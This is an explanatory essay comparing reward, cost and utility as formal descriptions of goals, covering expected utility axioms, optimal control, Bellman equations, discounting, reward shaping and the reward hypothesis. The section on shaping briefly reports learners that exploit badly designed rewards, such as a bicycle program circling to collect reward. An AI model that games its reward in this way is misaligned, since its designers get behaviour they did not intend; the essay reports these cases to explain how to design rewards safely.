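# Reward, Cost and Utility as Ways of Describing Goal-Directed Behaviour

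## What are reward, cost and utility, and where does each idea come from?

Reward, cost and utility are numbers that people use to state a goal precisely. Rewards belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn by trial and error. Each reward attaches to one step of behaviour, and the goal is to make their total large. Costs belong to optimal control, the branch of engineering that looks for the best way to steer machines and processes. Each cost attaches to one step or to the final state, and the goal is to make the total small. Utilities belong to expected utility theory, which economists and philosophers share. Each utility attaches to an outcome, and a person prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility, which is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

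These fields developed around different practical problems, but their mathematics overlaps so much that a goal written in one field's terms often has an exact equivalent in another's. They differ more in where the numbers for reward, cost or utility come from.

We can compare reward, cost and utility using a device that keeps a room near 20 °C. If x is the room's deviation from 20 °C in degrees, then x = 2 at 22 °C and x = −1 at 19 °C.

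### The common parts

Attaching numbers to behaviour requires a description of the system. The *state* is the situation the system is in. In 1958 the engineer Rudolf Kalman and his co-author Koepcke described it as a set of numbers that determines a machine's whole future behaviour, given its future inputs. Bernhard and Deschamps (2017), in *Kalman on dynamics and control*, quote that definition as typical of a notion that was still imprecise. For the room, x can be the state if the heater acts at once. If the radiator stays warm for half an hour after the valve closes, two rooms at x = 1 may be heading for different temperatures, so the state must also include the radiator's temperature. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning, say that a state has the Markov property when it includes everything about the past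 that makes a difference to the future. They treat this as a requirement on the choice of state variables.

An *action* is something the system can do in a state; here, a heater setting. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action based on what the system has seen, and the choice may be random with fixed probabilities. A *history* is the sequence of all states (or observations) and actions up to some time. *Noise* is any random influence, such as someone opening a window, that lets the same action in the same state lead to different results.

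### Utility and the choice between gambles

Utility is the oldest of the three ideas. The mathematician Daniel Bernoulli used it in 1738 to explain why people with the same information can sensibly make different bets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives his example of a lottery ticket that costs 9,000 ducats and has a one-half probability of paying 20,000. The buyer gains 1,000 ducats on average. Bernoulli thought it would be reasonable for a rich man to buy the ticket but not for a pauper, because an extra ducat is worth less to someone who already has many. He let utility grow as the logarithm of wealth, which makes the ticket a good buy only for someone who owns more than 49,500 ducats.

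Later writers such as Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick took utility to be pleasure or happiness. That left the problem of how to weigh one good against another, say the life of an ascetic monk against that of a happy libertine. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and the mathematician John von Neumann with the economist Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, avoided this problem by starting from preferences between gambles and deriving utility from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a person who ranks a holiday in Amsterdam below one in Bangkok, and Bangkok below Cardiff. Her utility for Bangkok is found by adjusting the chances in a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam until she is indifferent between the lottery and Bangkok. If she is indifferent when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up her scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff.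 The numbers at the ends of the scale are arbitrary. If Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, Bangkok is 0.75, and if Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5, Bangkok is 4.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out which preferences allow this. Write A ≼ B when the chooser finds B at least as good as A, A ~ B when she is indifferent, and {pA, (1−p)B} for a lottery that yields A with probability p and B otherwise. The options may be outcomes or lotteries. There are four axioms:

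- Completeness: the chooser can compare any two options. For all A and B, A ≼ B or B ≼ A.
- Transitivity: the comparisons form a consistent order. If A ≼ B and B ≼ C, then A ≼ C.
- Continuity: for any option that ranks between two others, some mixture of those two is exactly as good. If A ≼ B ≼ C, there is a p from 0 to 1 such that {pA, (1−p)C} ~ B.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, leaves their order as it was. For every C and every p above 0, A ≼ B exactly when {pA, (1−p)C} ≼ {pB, (1−p)C}.

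The theorem concerns a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries over them, where a lottery whose prizes are lotteries counts as the simple lottery with the same overall chances. A person's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u from outcomes to real numbers such that, for any lotteries L and L′,

L ≼ L′ ⇔ Σₖ pₖ u(oₖ) ≤ Σₖ p′ₖ u(oₖ),

where pₖ and p′ₖ are the chances of outcome oₖ under L and L′. Any other function that does the same job has the form a·u + b, with a greater than 0.

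The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump. Someone who will swap A for B and B for C, but who strictly prefers A to C, will also pay a little to swap C back for A. She then has what she started with, minus the money, and can repeat the cycle. Completeness is harder to defend when the options are very different. For example, it is not obvious that everyone must have a view on whether two more people should learn to read or two more should reach the age of sixty. Continuity seems wrong to people who say they would accept no risk of death, however small, for $10, although the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, which carries a small risk of death. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices in which many people violate Independence without seeming irrational.

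For the room, the chooser is the householder and the outcomes are temperatures. Suppose she is indifferent between 21 °C for certain and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of 20 °C and a 1/4 chance of 22 °C. The utility −x², where x is the difference from 20 °C, fits her preferences because −1 = 3/4 · 0 + 1/4 · (−4). A neighbour whose utility is −|x| ranks every certain temperature in the same order, yet he would take the gamble, and would be indifferent only if the chance of 22 °C rose to one half. Changing a utility function can therefore change which choice has the highest expected utility, even when the ranking of outcomes stays the same. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the chance of rain is 60% and the outcomes are walking wet, dry with an umbrella, or dry without one. With utilities of 0, 5 and 10, taking the umbrella scores 5 against 4 for leaving it. With utilities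 of 2, 4 and 8, which rank the outcomes in the same order, leaving it scores 4.4 against 4 for taking it.

### Cost and the steering of a known system

Richard Bellman, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, was interested in planning problems such as running production lines, scheduling patients at a clinic and replacing factory machinery. In *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, Bellman (1954) treated all of these as multi-stage decision processes, in which a series of decisions changes the state and the planner wants the best result by a criterion fixed beforehand. Listing every possible sequence of decisions soon becomes impractical, but Bellman pointed out that the planner needs only a rule, or policy, that gives the right decision for the current state. The equation for finding such a rule is now called the Bellman equation. When chance is involved, a decision determines only a probability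 distribution over the next states, and Bellman judged a policy by its average result.

Bellman maximised a "return". In one of his problems, the return is the expected amount of gold that a fragile machine digs from two mines before it breaks down. Control engineers more often minimise a cost, but dynamic programming works the same way for both. In *Dynamic Programming and Feedback Control*, Bellman and Kalaba (1959) applied it to feedback control, where a controller repeatedly measures a system and corrects it. They treated this as a multi-stage decision process too.

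The engineers already had a problem of this type, which was to hold a system near a desired condition without using too much effort. Kalman dated its modern form to Wiener and Hall, at about 1943. According to Bernhard and Deschamps, the earlier solutions relied on frequency analysis and did not easily lead to efficient algorithms, especially for systems with several inputs and outputs. In his 1960 paper, Kalman worked directly with the system's state, and the Apollo lunar programme soon used the theory.

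The problem is "linear-quadratic" because the law of motion is linear and the cost consists of squares. In words, the state changes at a rate that is a weighted sum of the present state and the present control. The cost adds up squared deviations and squared effort over a period, with a further charge for any deviation at the end. The task is to find the control law with the smallest total. In symbols, with the state x and the control u as vectors, a dot for the rate of change and a prime for the transpose:

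ẋ = Fx + Gu

minimise x(t₁)′M x(t₁) + ∫ (x′Qx + u′Ru) dt, from t₀ to t₁.

F and G describe the system, and the engineer must know them. M, Q and R are weights that the engineer chooses. M and Q may be zero but may never turn a deviation into a gain, and R (which has nothing to do with reward) must put a positive price on every effort. Kalman's solution is a rule that multiplies the current state by a matrix:

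u = −R⁻¹G′P x, where −Ṗ = PF + F′P − PGR⁻¹G′P + Q and P(t₁) = M.

P satisfies a Riccati equation, which is solved backwards from the end of the period. The minimum total cost from a starting state x₀ is x₀′P(t₀)x₀.

In the room example, every quantity is a single number. Let ẋ = −0.75x + u, with time in hours and u standing for the heating above or below the level that holds 20 °C. If x² and u² each have a weight of 1 and the period is very long, P settles at 0.5, the positive root of P² + 1.5P − 1 = 0, and the best rule is u = −0.5x. A room that starts two degrees off then has a total cost of 0.5 · 2² = 2. If the weight on u² rises to 4, the multiplier falls from 0.5 to about 0.15 and the device corrects more gently. Only the x² term expresses the goal of staying near 20 °C. The u² term reflects the price of heat, and the theorem also needs it, because without it the control with the lowest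 cost would be an unlimited burst.

### Reward and learning from a single number

Kalman's engineer knows F and G, whereas a learner in Sutton and Barto's setting may have to act without knowing how its surroundings respond. Andrew Barto and his student Richard Sutton began studying this subject in the late 1970s at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, while exploring Harry Klopf's hypothesis that neurons behave like hedonists, seeking pleasure and avoiding pain. In the Communications of the ACM interview *Developing the Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Barto recalls that Klopf rejected homeostasis, or keeping things the same, as a model of biological systems. Intelligence, in Barto's words, is "about maximizing". Mathematically, though, a device that only keeps a room at 20 °C is also maximising a quantity, −x², where x is the deviation from 20 °C.

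Sutton puts more emphasis on the kind of feedback, which is evaluative. The learner finds out how well an action turned out, but never which action would have been right.

The formal setting is the Markov decision process. At each step the learner, or agent, observes the state and picks an action. Everything outside the agent is the environment, from which come a reward and the next state, with probabilities that depend only on the present state and action. In symbols there is a set of states, a set of actions and a function

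p(s′, r | s, a) = the probability of next state s′ and reward r, given state s and action a.

A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent's aim is a large expected return, where

return = rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + γ²rₜ₊₃ + …

and γ is the discount factor, between 0 and 1. With γ below 1 and limits on the size of the rewards, the sum stays finite even if the task never ends. A room stuck one degree off for ever, with a reward of −1 at each step and γ = 0.9, has a return of −10.

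A state's value is the expected return from that state onwards, which can differ a good deal from the reward there. Sutton and Barto give the example of an agent wandering at random on a grid, again with γ = 0.9. One cell gives a reward of 10 but has a value of only 8.8, because the next move puts the agent near an edge where it is likely to collect penalties. Another gives a reward of 5 and has a value of 5.3.

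Sutton and Barto also place the reward outside the agent, even when the hardware that computes it sits inside the same body. They count anything the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment. In the room device, the thermometer and the circuit that computes −x² share a plastic case with the learning program, but they belong to the environment because the program cannot change them. The designer chooses the formula, and Sutton and Barto advise rewarding only the result the designer wants. A chess program that earns reward for capturing pieces may learn to capture them and lose the game. They also propose that all goals can be expressed as a sum of rewards, which is a much larger claim than the definition of the process requires.

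### Who supplies the number

| | Reward | Cost | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it is a function of | One step: state, action and next state | One moment's state and control, plus the final state | An outcome, which may be a whole history |
| Who supplies it | The designer, by way of the environment | The engineer | The chooser's own preferences |
| Its place in the theory | An input, which the learner meets one number at a time | An input, as a known formula | A summary of preferences |
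| The room | −x² at each step | x² at each moment | 21 °C for certain ~ a 3/4 chance of 20 °C and a 1/4 chance of 22 °C |

The table's entries for the room agree about a single temperature at a single time, but they can disagree about a whole day. A running total of x² makes one hour at 10 °C exactly as bad as four hours at 15 °C, since both come to 100. A householder with a baby in the room might much prefer the four milder hours. That preference is consistent with the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which constrain how she ranks gambles over daily temperature records, but she can rank the records themselves in any order.

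Cost and reward are specified first, and behaviour is derived from them. An engineer who changes the weights gets a different controller, as the fall from 0.5 to 0.15 showed. Utility is instead derived from preferences, so how much it can explain depends on what a preference is. Some economists identify preference with choice, in which case completeness holds automatically, because a person facing two options must end up with one of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most philosophers and decision theorists take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice. On that view completeness can fail, because a person may have no judgement about some pairs.

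Hampton, Zynda, and Meacham and Weisberg (all cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) raise another objection to reading the theorem as psychology. They argue that a utility function can represent a person's preferences even if she does not have one. The same choices also fit a description in which her degrees of belief break the laws of probability and she does not maximise expected utility. A defender can answer that having a utility function is nothing more than having the preferences, but must then explain why the expected-utility description is more useful than the alternatives.

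## How is a goal translated from one vocabulary into another?

Changing the sign of a cost turns it into a reward, and translating the goal of a single decision takes little more than that. When there are many steps, some large changes to the rewards leave the best behaviour unchanged, but adding 2 to every reward can reverse it.

### A dictionary

Bertsekas (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control*, matches 26 terms from reinforcement learning with the terms that control engineers use. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, does something similar for economists. The main entries are:

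| Reinforcement learning | Optimal control | Economics |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Controller | Decision-maker |
| Environment | System, or plant | Market and institutions |
| State s | State x | State x |
| Action a | Control u | Choice d |
| Transition probabilities p | System function f | Law of motion |
| Reward r | Cost per stage g, where g = −r | Utility in one period |
| Return | Total cost, with the sign changed | Present discounted value |
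| Value V | Cost-to-go J, where J = −V | Value before the choice |
| Action value Q | Q-factor, with the sign changed | Choice-specific value |
| Discount factor γ | Discount factor α | Discount factor β |
| Maximise | Minimise | Maximise |

An action value is the expected return from taking a particular action now and following the policy afterwards. Rawat warns that reward and utility match only roughly, since economists have to estimate utility from people's choices.

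The letters differ for historical reasons. Powell, in *Notational conflicts in the RL literature*, traces s, a and r to the discrete Markov decision processes of Bellman's time, while Bertsekas keeps the older notation of optimal control. The letter u can mean either a control or a utility, so from here on u is a control and U is a utility. The name "reinforcement learning" also depends on the choice of sign. LaValle, in *Terminology*, suggests that a field that minimised costs might have been called "cost-based learning".

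### The Bellman equation in both signs

The Bellman equation relates the best total available from one state to the best totals available from the states that may come next. In reinforcement learning it reads

V\*(s) = maxₐ Σ p(s′, r | s, a) [r + γV\*(s′)],

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′ and rewards r, and V\*(s) is the largest expected return from s. In control, with E for the average over chance, x′ for the next state and γ for the discount factor, it reads

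J\*(x) = minᵤ E[g(x, u) + γJ\*(x′)],

where J\*(x) is the smallest expected cost-to-go. The largest of several numbers is minus the smallest of their negatives. If r = −g, then V\* = −J\*, each equation turns into the other, and the same action is best in both.

Bertsekas illustrates the equation with a scheduling problem. A machine must perform operations A, B, C and D, with B after A and D after C. Starting the machine has a cost, and so does each changeover. The calculation runs backwards from the end. After C, doing A next costs 4 with 3 still to come, and doing D next costs 6 with 5 still to come, so the cost-to-go is the smaller of 7 and 11. A similar calculation gives 8 after A. Starting with A costs 5 and starting with C costs 3, so the two totals are 5 + 8 = 13 and 3 + 7 = 10. The smaller is 10, for the order C, A, B, D. A planner who counts rewards takes the larger of −13 and −10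 and chooses the same order.

Working backwards is valid because the last part of a best plan must be a best plan for what remains. In Bertsekas's example, if the fastest drive from Los Angeles to Boston goes through Chicago, the part from Chicago to Boston is also the fastest drive between those two cities.

### The discount factor as a chance of stopping

One way to understand the γ in both equations is as the chance that the process continues. Sutton and Barto, in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, treat the end of a task as a state that the agent can never leave and that gives only zero rewards. Suppose that after every step there is a 10% chance of moving to that state. The first reward arrives for certain, the next with probability 0.9, the one after that with probability 0.81, and so on. The expected total, without any discounting, is

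r₁ + 0.9r₂ + 0.81r₃ + …,

which is the discounted return for γ = 0.9. The expected number of steps is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The return of −10 for a room stuck one degree off can therefore mean either that later steps count for less or that the device runs for ten steps on average.

This equivalence holds only if the chance of stopping is the same in every state and after every action, and only for the average total. If every step gives a reward of 1, the discounted return is exactly 10, but with random stopping the total is 1 in a tenth of cases and above 20 in about an eighth. Someone who cares about that spread would not treat the two as equal.

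Economists usually read the discount factor, γ, as a fact about a person: how much she prefers earlier rewards to later ones. In reinforcement learning, according to Rawat, it is often a setting that the user picks, partly because it keeps infinite sums of rewards finite and makes repeated use of the Bellman equation converge. But changing γ can change the goal, so anyone translating the problem has to keep γ the same. In one of Sutton and Barto's exercises, going left gives rewards of 1 and then 0, going right gives 0 and then 2, and both routes lead back to the start. Going left forever is worth 1/(1 − γ²) and going right forever is worth 2γ/(1 − γ²), so right is better only when γ is above 0.5.

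### One decision in three vocabularies

Suppose the room is at 22 °C, so that x = 2, and the device can take off u degrees in a single step. The cost is the square of the deviation that remains plus the square of the effort, (2 − u)² + u². Its slope is −2(2 − u) + 2u, which is zero at u = 1, where the cost is 1 + 1 = 2. A reinforcement learner would maximise the negative of this cost. An economist might prefer a utility such as U = 10 − 3 × cost. All three descriptions pick u = 1:

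| Correction u | Cost | Reward | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | −4 | −2 |
| 0.25 | 3.125 | −3.125 | 0.625 |
| 1 | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | −4 | −2 |

Cost and utility also agree about gambles. For example, an unreliable device might correct by 1 half the time and do nothing the other half, while a weak but reliable device always corrects by 0.25. The unreliable device has the lower expected cost (3 versus 3.125) and the higher expected utility (1 versus 0.625). The agreement holds because the expected value of mU + b is m times the expected value of U, plus b, so if m is positive, the gamble with the higher expected utility still ranks higher.

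Other changes can keep u = 1 ranked first but still alter choices between gambles. With a utility of −cost², the unreliable device scores −10 and the weak one about −9.77, so the weak one is preferred. Only rescaling and shifting always preserve these choices, as the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem implies. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way, differing only in their zero point and the size of a degree.

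LaValle (2020), in *Constructing a utility function*, describes the translation from preferences to costs. The reward for an action is the utility of the outcome it leads to, and the cost is minus that reward. Minimising expected cost then gives the chooser what she prefers, provided that the utility function was derived from her preferences. LaValle adds that in most applications people write down utilities and costs without checking this, so they shouldn't trust a rule too much just because it is optimal. The method also covers only a single decision. Splitting the utility of a whole history into rewards for each step requires further conditions on preferences.

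### Adding a constant to every reward

Multiplying every reward by 3 multiplies every return by 3, so the order of the policies stays the same. Adding a positive constant to every reward can change the order, because the constant is added at every step and longer histories gain more. A constant added to utility is added only once per history, so every history gains the same amount.

Adding a constant to every reward does not change which policy is best in a task that never ends. With γ = 0.9, adding 2 to every reward adds 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 20 to the value of every state under every policy. The best policy also stays the same in a task with a fixed number of steps, but it can change when the agent's choices affect how long the task lasts.

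Suppose an agent is three steps from an exit and receives a reward of −1 for each step, with no discounting. The task ends when the agent leaves or after ten steps. Leaving by the shortest route gives a return of −3 and staying gives −10, so the agent leaves. If the designer adds 2 to the reward for every step, it becomes +1. Leaving by the shortest route then gives a return of 3 and staying gives 10, so the agent stays until time runs out. Adding 1 instead would make every return zero, and the agent would have no reason to prefer either option.

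The order changes because the steps after the exit don't receive the extra 2. If the designer also adds 2 for each of those steps, up to the tenth, leaving returns 3 × 1 + 7 × 2 = 17 and staying still returns 10. The difference is 7, the same as between −3 and −10.

### Potential-based shaping

A learner that gets no reward until it reaches a distant goal may wander for a long time, so designers add extra rewards for apparent progress, a practice known as shaping. The learner may then collect these rewards without reaching the goal. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm reported that a program learning to ride a bicycle towards a goal rode in a loop instead, collecting the extra reward repeatedly.

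Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known bugs of this sort to the form of the extra rewards, and identified a form that is safe. The designer picks any function Φ of the state, known as a potential, and adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for every move from a state s to a state s′. Over the first three steps of a history, the discounted additions are

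[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

The potentials of the intermediate states cancel, so after T steps the total addition is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the task never ends, the first term approaches 0 as T grows, provided that γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. If the task ends, the designer sets Φ to 0 at the final state, which removes the first term. Either way, the return changes by −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state, so the agent's actions cannot affect it.

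For the agent near the exit, a natural potential is minus the number of steps to the exit. Each step closer then adds 1 to the reward and each step away subtracts 1, so a loop adds nothing overall. Leaving returns −3 + 3 = 0. Staying returns −10 + 3 = −7, where the 3 is added when time runs out because the potential is reset from −3 to 0. The difference is again 7. A designer who forgets to reset the potential at the time limit in effect rewards the agent for its position at that moment, which could change the best policy in some tasks.

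The harmless shift of every reward by a constant in an endless task is a special case of shaping. With γ = 0.9 and a potential of −20 in every state, shaping adds −18 + 20 = 2 to the reward at each step. This is not possible in a task that can end, because the potential at the end must be 0.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any change other than positive scaling or a potential-based change can make a bad policy look best in some environment. A designer who knows nothing about the environment can therefore safely use only these two kinds of change.

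In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora compared two learners. One receives shaping rewards, and the other receives the original rewards but starts with action-value estimates that include the potential. Wiewiora proved that both make the same updates throughout learning. Shaping with a potential therefore gives the learner a first guess about which states are good, and experience can correct that guess. This fits Sutton and Barto's advice to put hints about how to reach a goal into the initial values rather than into the reward.

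### Which changes preserve which behaviour

A designer who knows the environment has more freedom. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out how much more in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, for tasks with finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below 1.

A small problem from Rawat's survey is a convenient test case. Each period, a manager keeps or replaces a bus engine whose mileage is low or high. Keeping a low-mileage engine gives a reward of 1, and half the time its mileage then becomes high. Keeping a high-mileage engine gives a reward of 0.2, and its mileage stays high. Replacing an engine gives a reward of −0.5 and always leads to a low-mileage engine. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the best policy is to keep the engine at low mileage and replace it at high mileage. The low-mileage state then has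 a value of 5.34 and the high-mileage state a value of 4.31.

One can also move reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the action's average reward, which Skalse and colleagues call S′-redistribution. For example, keeping a low-mileage engine could give a reward of 2 if the mileage stays low and 0 if it becomes high. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the average is still 1 and every policy has the same expected return as before.

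There is still more freedom if only the best policy matters. Keeping a high-mileage engine is already a mistake, so its reward can fall from 0.2 to −2 without affecting the best policy. The general rule is to choose any function ψ of the state and set the rewards so that, for every state s and action a,

E[r + γψ(s′)] ≤ ψ(s),

with equality for exactly those actions that were best before. The function ψ then becomes the new V\*. Skalse and colleagues call this an optimality-preserving transformation. It can rearrange the policies below the top. Starting from low mileage, a manager who never replaces the engine originally gets 3.45, far better than the −5 of one who replaces it every period. After the change to −2, never replacing gets −14.5 and comes out far worse.

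That rearrangement matters in practice because learning algorithms often settle on a policy that is not the best one. Skalse and colleagues suggested that preserving the ranking of all policies may be prudent, but left open which changes do so. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order if and only if positive scaling, potential-based shaping and S′-redistribution can turn one into the other.

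| What has to stay the same | Changes to the rewards that preserve it | Proved by |
|---|---|---|
| The best policies, whatever the environment | Positive scaling and shaping | Ng and colleagues |
| The best policies in one environment | Any optimality-preserving transformation | Skalse and colleagues |
| The ranking of all policies in one environment | Positive scaling, shaping and S′-redistribution | Skalse and Abate |
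| Preferences between gambles over whole histories | Positive scaling, and shaping with the same potential at every starting state | Skalse and colleagues |
| The choices of an agent that makes random mistakes | Shaping and S′-redistribution, but not scaling | Skalse and colleagues |

The entry for gambles over histories connects rewards to utility. If the utility of a history is its return, the only changes to returns that preserve the chooser's preferences are a positive rescaling and a shift by the same amount for every history. Shaping shifts a return by −Φ(s₀), so it preserves those preferences only if all starting states have the same potential. Rewards for steps that can never occur may also change freely. Suppose the bus manager's potential is 5 at low mileage and 0 at high mileage. The best policy for running an engine stays the same, but the values of the low- and high-mileage states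 become 0.34 and 4.31, so a manager who used those values to decide which engine to buy would pick the high-mileage one.

When an agent makes random mistakes, the size of the rewards affects how often it makes them. A common model, which Skalse and colleagues call Boltzmann-rational, gives each action a probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is its action value under the best policy and a larger β means fewer mistakes. At high mileage, the action value of replacing the engine is 0.23 higher than that of keeping it. With β = 1, the manager replaces it 56% of the time. If every reward is ten times as large, the manager replaces it 91% of the time. Economists call the same formula the logit model, but Rawat notes that they interpret the randomness differently. In reinforcement learning, the agent acts randomly because it does not know its environment, whereas in the economists' model people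 choose without error, and their choices look random only because the observer cannot see all their tastes.

Skalse and Abate also developed a way to measure how far apart two reward functions are when they are not equivalent. Comparing the numbers directly is misleading, because multiplying all the rewards by 100 changes the numbers greatly without changing the ranking of policies, while a set of very small rewards is numerically close to its own negative, which ranks the policies in reverse. Their method first removes any differences due to shaping and S′-redistribution, for example by using the value function of a fixed policy as the potential and then averaging over next states. It then divides out the overall scale and measures the remaining distance. They proved that this distance is small exactly when optimising one reward function in place of the other can cause only a small loss,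 measured as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst policies.

Results that hold in one environment can fail when the environment changes. Suppose the buses move to a hillier city, where a low-mileage engine has a 90% chance of reaching high mileage each period. With the original rewards, the best policy is still to replace the engine at high mileage. With the redistributed rewards of 2 and 0, keeping a low-mileage engine now gives an average reward of only 0.2, the same as keeping a high-mileage one, so the best policy is never to replace an engine. Skalse and colleagues proved that wherever the transition probabilities differ between two environments, a reward function equivalent to the true one in the first can have any expected reward in the second.

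## When can preferences over whole histories be written as a sum of rewards?

Shaping and rescaling start from a goal that someone has already written as rewards. Finding rewards that express what a person wants is harder. In 2004 Richard Sutton proposed that this is always possible. According to his reward hypothesis, having any goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives. If he is right, a method that can maximise any reward can pursue any goal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists the hypothesis among three assumptions that have shaped the modern field.

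### From whole histories to single steps

A utility can depend on a whole history, but a Markov reward depends only on the latest step. Suppose the householder with a baby cares only about the coldest hour of the day, so her utility is minus the largest drop below 20 °C. She then prefers four hours at 15 °C, which have a utility of −5, to one hour at 10 °C, which has a utility of −10.

There is a simple way to turn any such utility into rewards. If h is the history so far, t is the next step and h·t is the history with that step added, let the reward be the change in utility:

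r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h).

The intermediate utilities cancel, so the rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. If the temperatures in four successive hours are 20, 15, 15 and 10 °C, the householder's rewards are 0, −5, 0 and −5, which total −10.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, point out that this makes the hypothesis trivially true for anyone whose preferences satisfy the four utility axioms. But the reward is not Markov, because the two hours at 15 °C have different rewards when only one of them sets a new low for the day. Computing the rewards requires remembering the earlier hours, and for some utilities the entire history.

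### The fifth axiom

Bowling and colleagues showed that for a Markov reward to exist, preferences must satisfy one more axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference. It concerns the effect of putting the same step in front of two different histories.

Suppose the householder will have either a comfortable hour at 20 °C (A) or a cold hour at 15 °C (B), with equal chances. In one of the two cases there will first be a power cut (t), an hour at 18 °C, and she can choose in which. The chance of a power cut is one half either way, so her choice affects only which hour the power cut delays. If she is indifferent, then

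½(t·A) + ½B ~ ½(t·B) + ½A.

Someone who simply adds up −x², where x is the deviation from 20 °C, is indifferent. The power cut scores −4 and the cold hour −25, and both gambles average −14.5. Someone who discounts later hours by γ = 0.9 would rather have the power cut before the cold hour, because that postpones the cold. Her averages are −13.25 with the power cut before the cold hour and −14.5 with it before the comfortable one. Changing the chances makes her indifferent again, and the general axiom uses these adjusted chances. For all A, B and t,

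[1/(1+γ(t))] (t·A) + [γ(t)/(1+γ(t))] B ~ [1/(1+γ(t))] (t·B) + [γ(t)/(1+γ(t))] A.

With γ(t) = 0.9, the chances are about 0.53 and 0.47, and both gambles are worth about −13.9. Putting the step t in front of any two histories multiplies the difference in their utilities by γ(t). This factor lies between 0 and 1 and may vary from step to step, but for a given step it must be the same for every pair of histories.

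The theorem is that preferences over gambles on finite histories satisfy all five axioms if and only if some utility function u, Markov reward r and discount function γ represent them, with a utility of 0 for the empty history and

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

The main step of the proof is short. Let r(t) be the utility of the history that consists of t alone. Put h for A and the empty history for B in the axiom, take utilities, and multiply by 1 + γ(t). The left side becomes u(t·h) and the right side becomes r(t) + γ(t)u(h). Applying the equation repeatedly to a history of three steps gives

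r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃).

If γ(t) is the same number below 1 for every step, the sum is the usual discounted return, and if γ(t) is always 1, the sum is a plain total. A step with γ(t) = 0 ends an episode, since nothing after it counts. A person's preferences determine the discounting as well as the rewards. For example, if a step has a utility of −4 and the same step twice in a row has a utility of −7.6, its discount factor is 7.6/4 − 1 = 0.9. Bowling and colleagues built an algorithm on this comparison and also provide a computer-checkable version of the proof, written in the language Lean 4.

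The householder who cares only about the coldest hour violates the axiom. On its own, an hour at 10 °C has a utility of −10 and an hour at 20 °C has a utility of 0. With an hour at 15 °C first, the totals are −10 and −5, so the difference shrinks from 10 to 5, a factor of 0.5. But if we compare an hour at 15 °C with one at 20 °C, putting the same hour at 15 °C first shrinks the difference from 5 to 0, so no single γ(t) fits both pairs.

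The theorem fixes the rewards up to a positive scale factor, which rules out shaping because the preferences cover histories of every length. Shaping adds γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) to the total reward of a history that stops at the state s_T, which can change how that history ranks against others.

Bowling and colleagues also assume that one policy is at least as good as another if, from some length onwards, the histories it produces are always at least as good. Under this rule, two policies that keep overtaking each other for ever have no ranking. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) describe this rule as a natural way to compare policies, but only one of several. They liken rewards to the words of a language, because a reward of 7 gets its meaning only from the preferences that the whole reward function represents.

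### How the theorem came about

In 1960, the economist Tjalling Koopmans published the first axioms for discounted utility. He studied a simpler version of the problem, without gambles, in which streams of consumption are known in advance. His stationarity condition is that if two futures begin in the same way, changing their common beginning does not change which is better. Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, credits him with starting the study of recursive utility, which combines the value of consumption now with the value of everything that follows.

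Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, combined the four utility axioms with conditions on planning over time and found that together they do not imply a fixed discount factor. In one example, an agent walks along a cliff forever on a low, middle or high path. It can jump down a level but cannot climb back. Staying on the low path has a utility of 100, the middle path 0 and the high path 50. Routes with jumps also have utilities. With a fixed discount factor γ, no set of rewards for the three levels fits all these utilities. For example, with γ = 0.9, the rewards that fit the high path and the routes with jumps give the low path a utility of −30 and the middle path −20, which reverses their order.

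Pitis showed that the cliff utilities nevertheless satisfy the axioms. The axioms imply a discount factor that may depend on the state and action and may exceed 1 at some steps, as long as the distant future counts for less and less. A fixed discount factor can still reproduce the utility of the best policy, but it may misstate how much worse other policies are.

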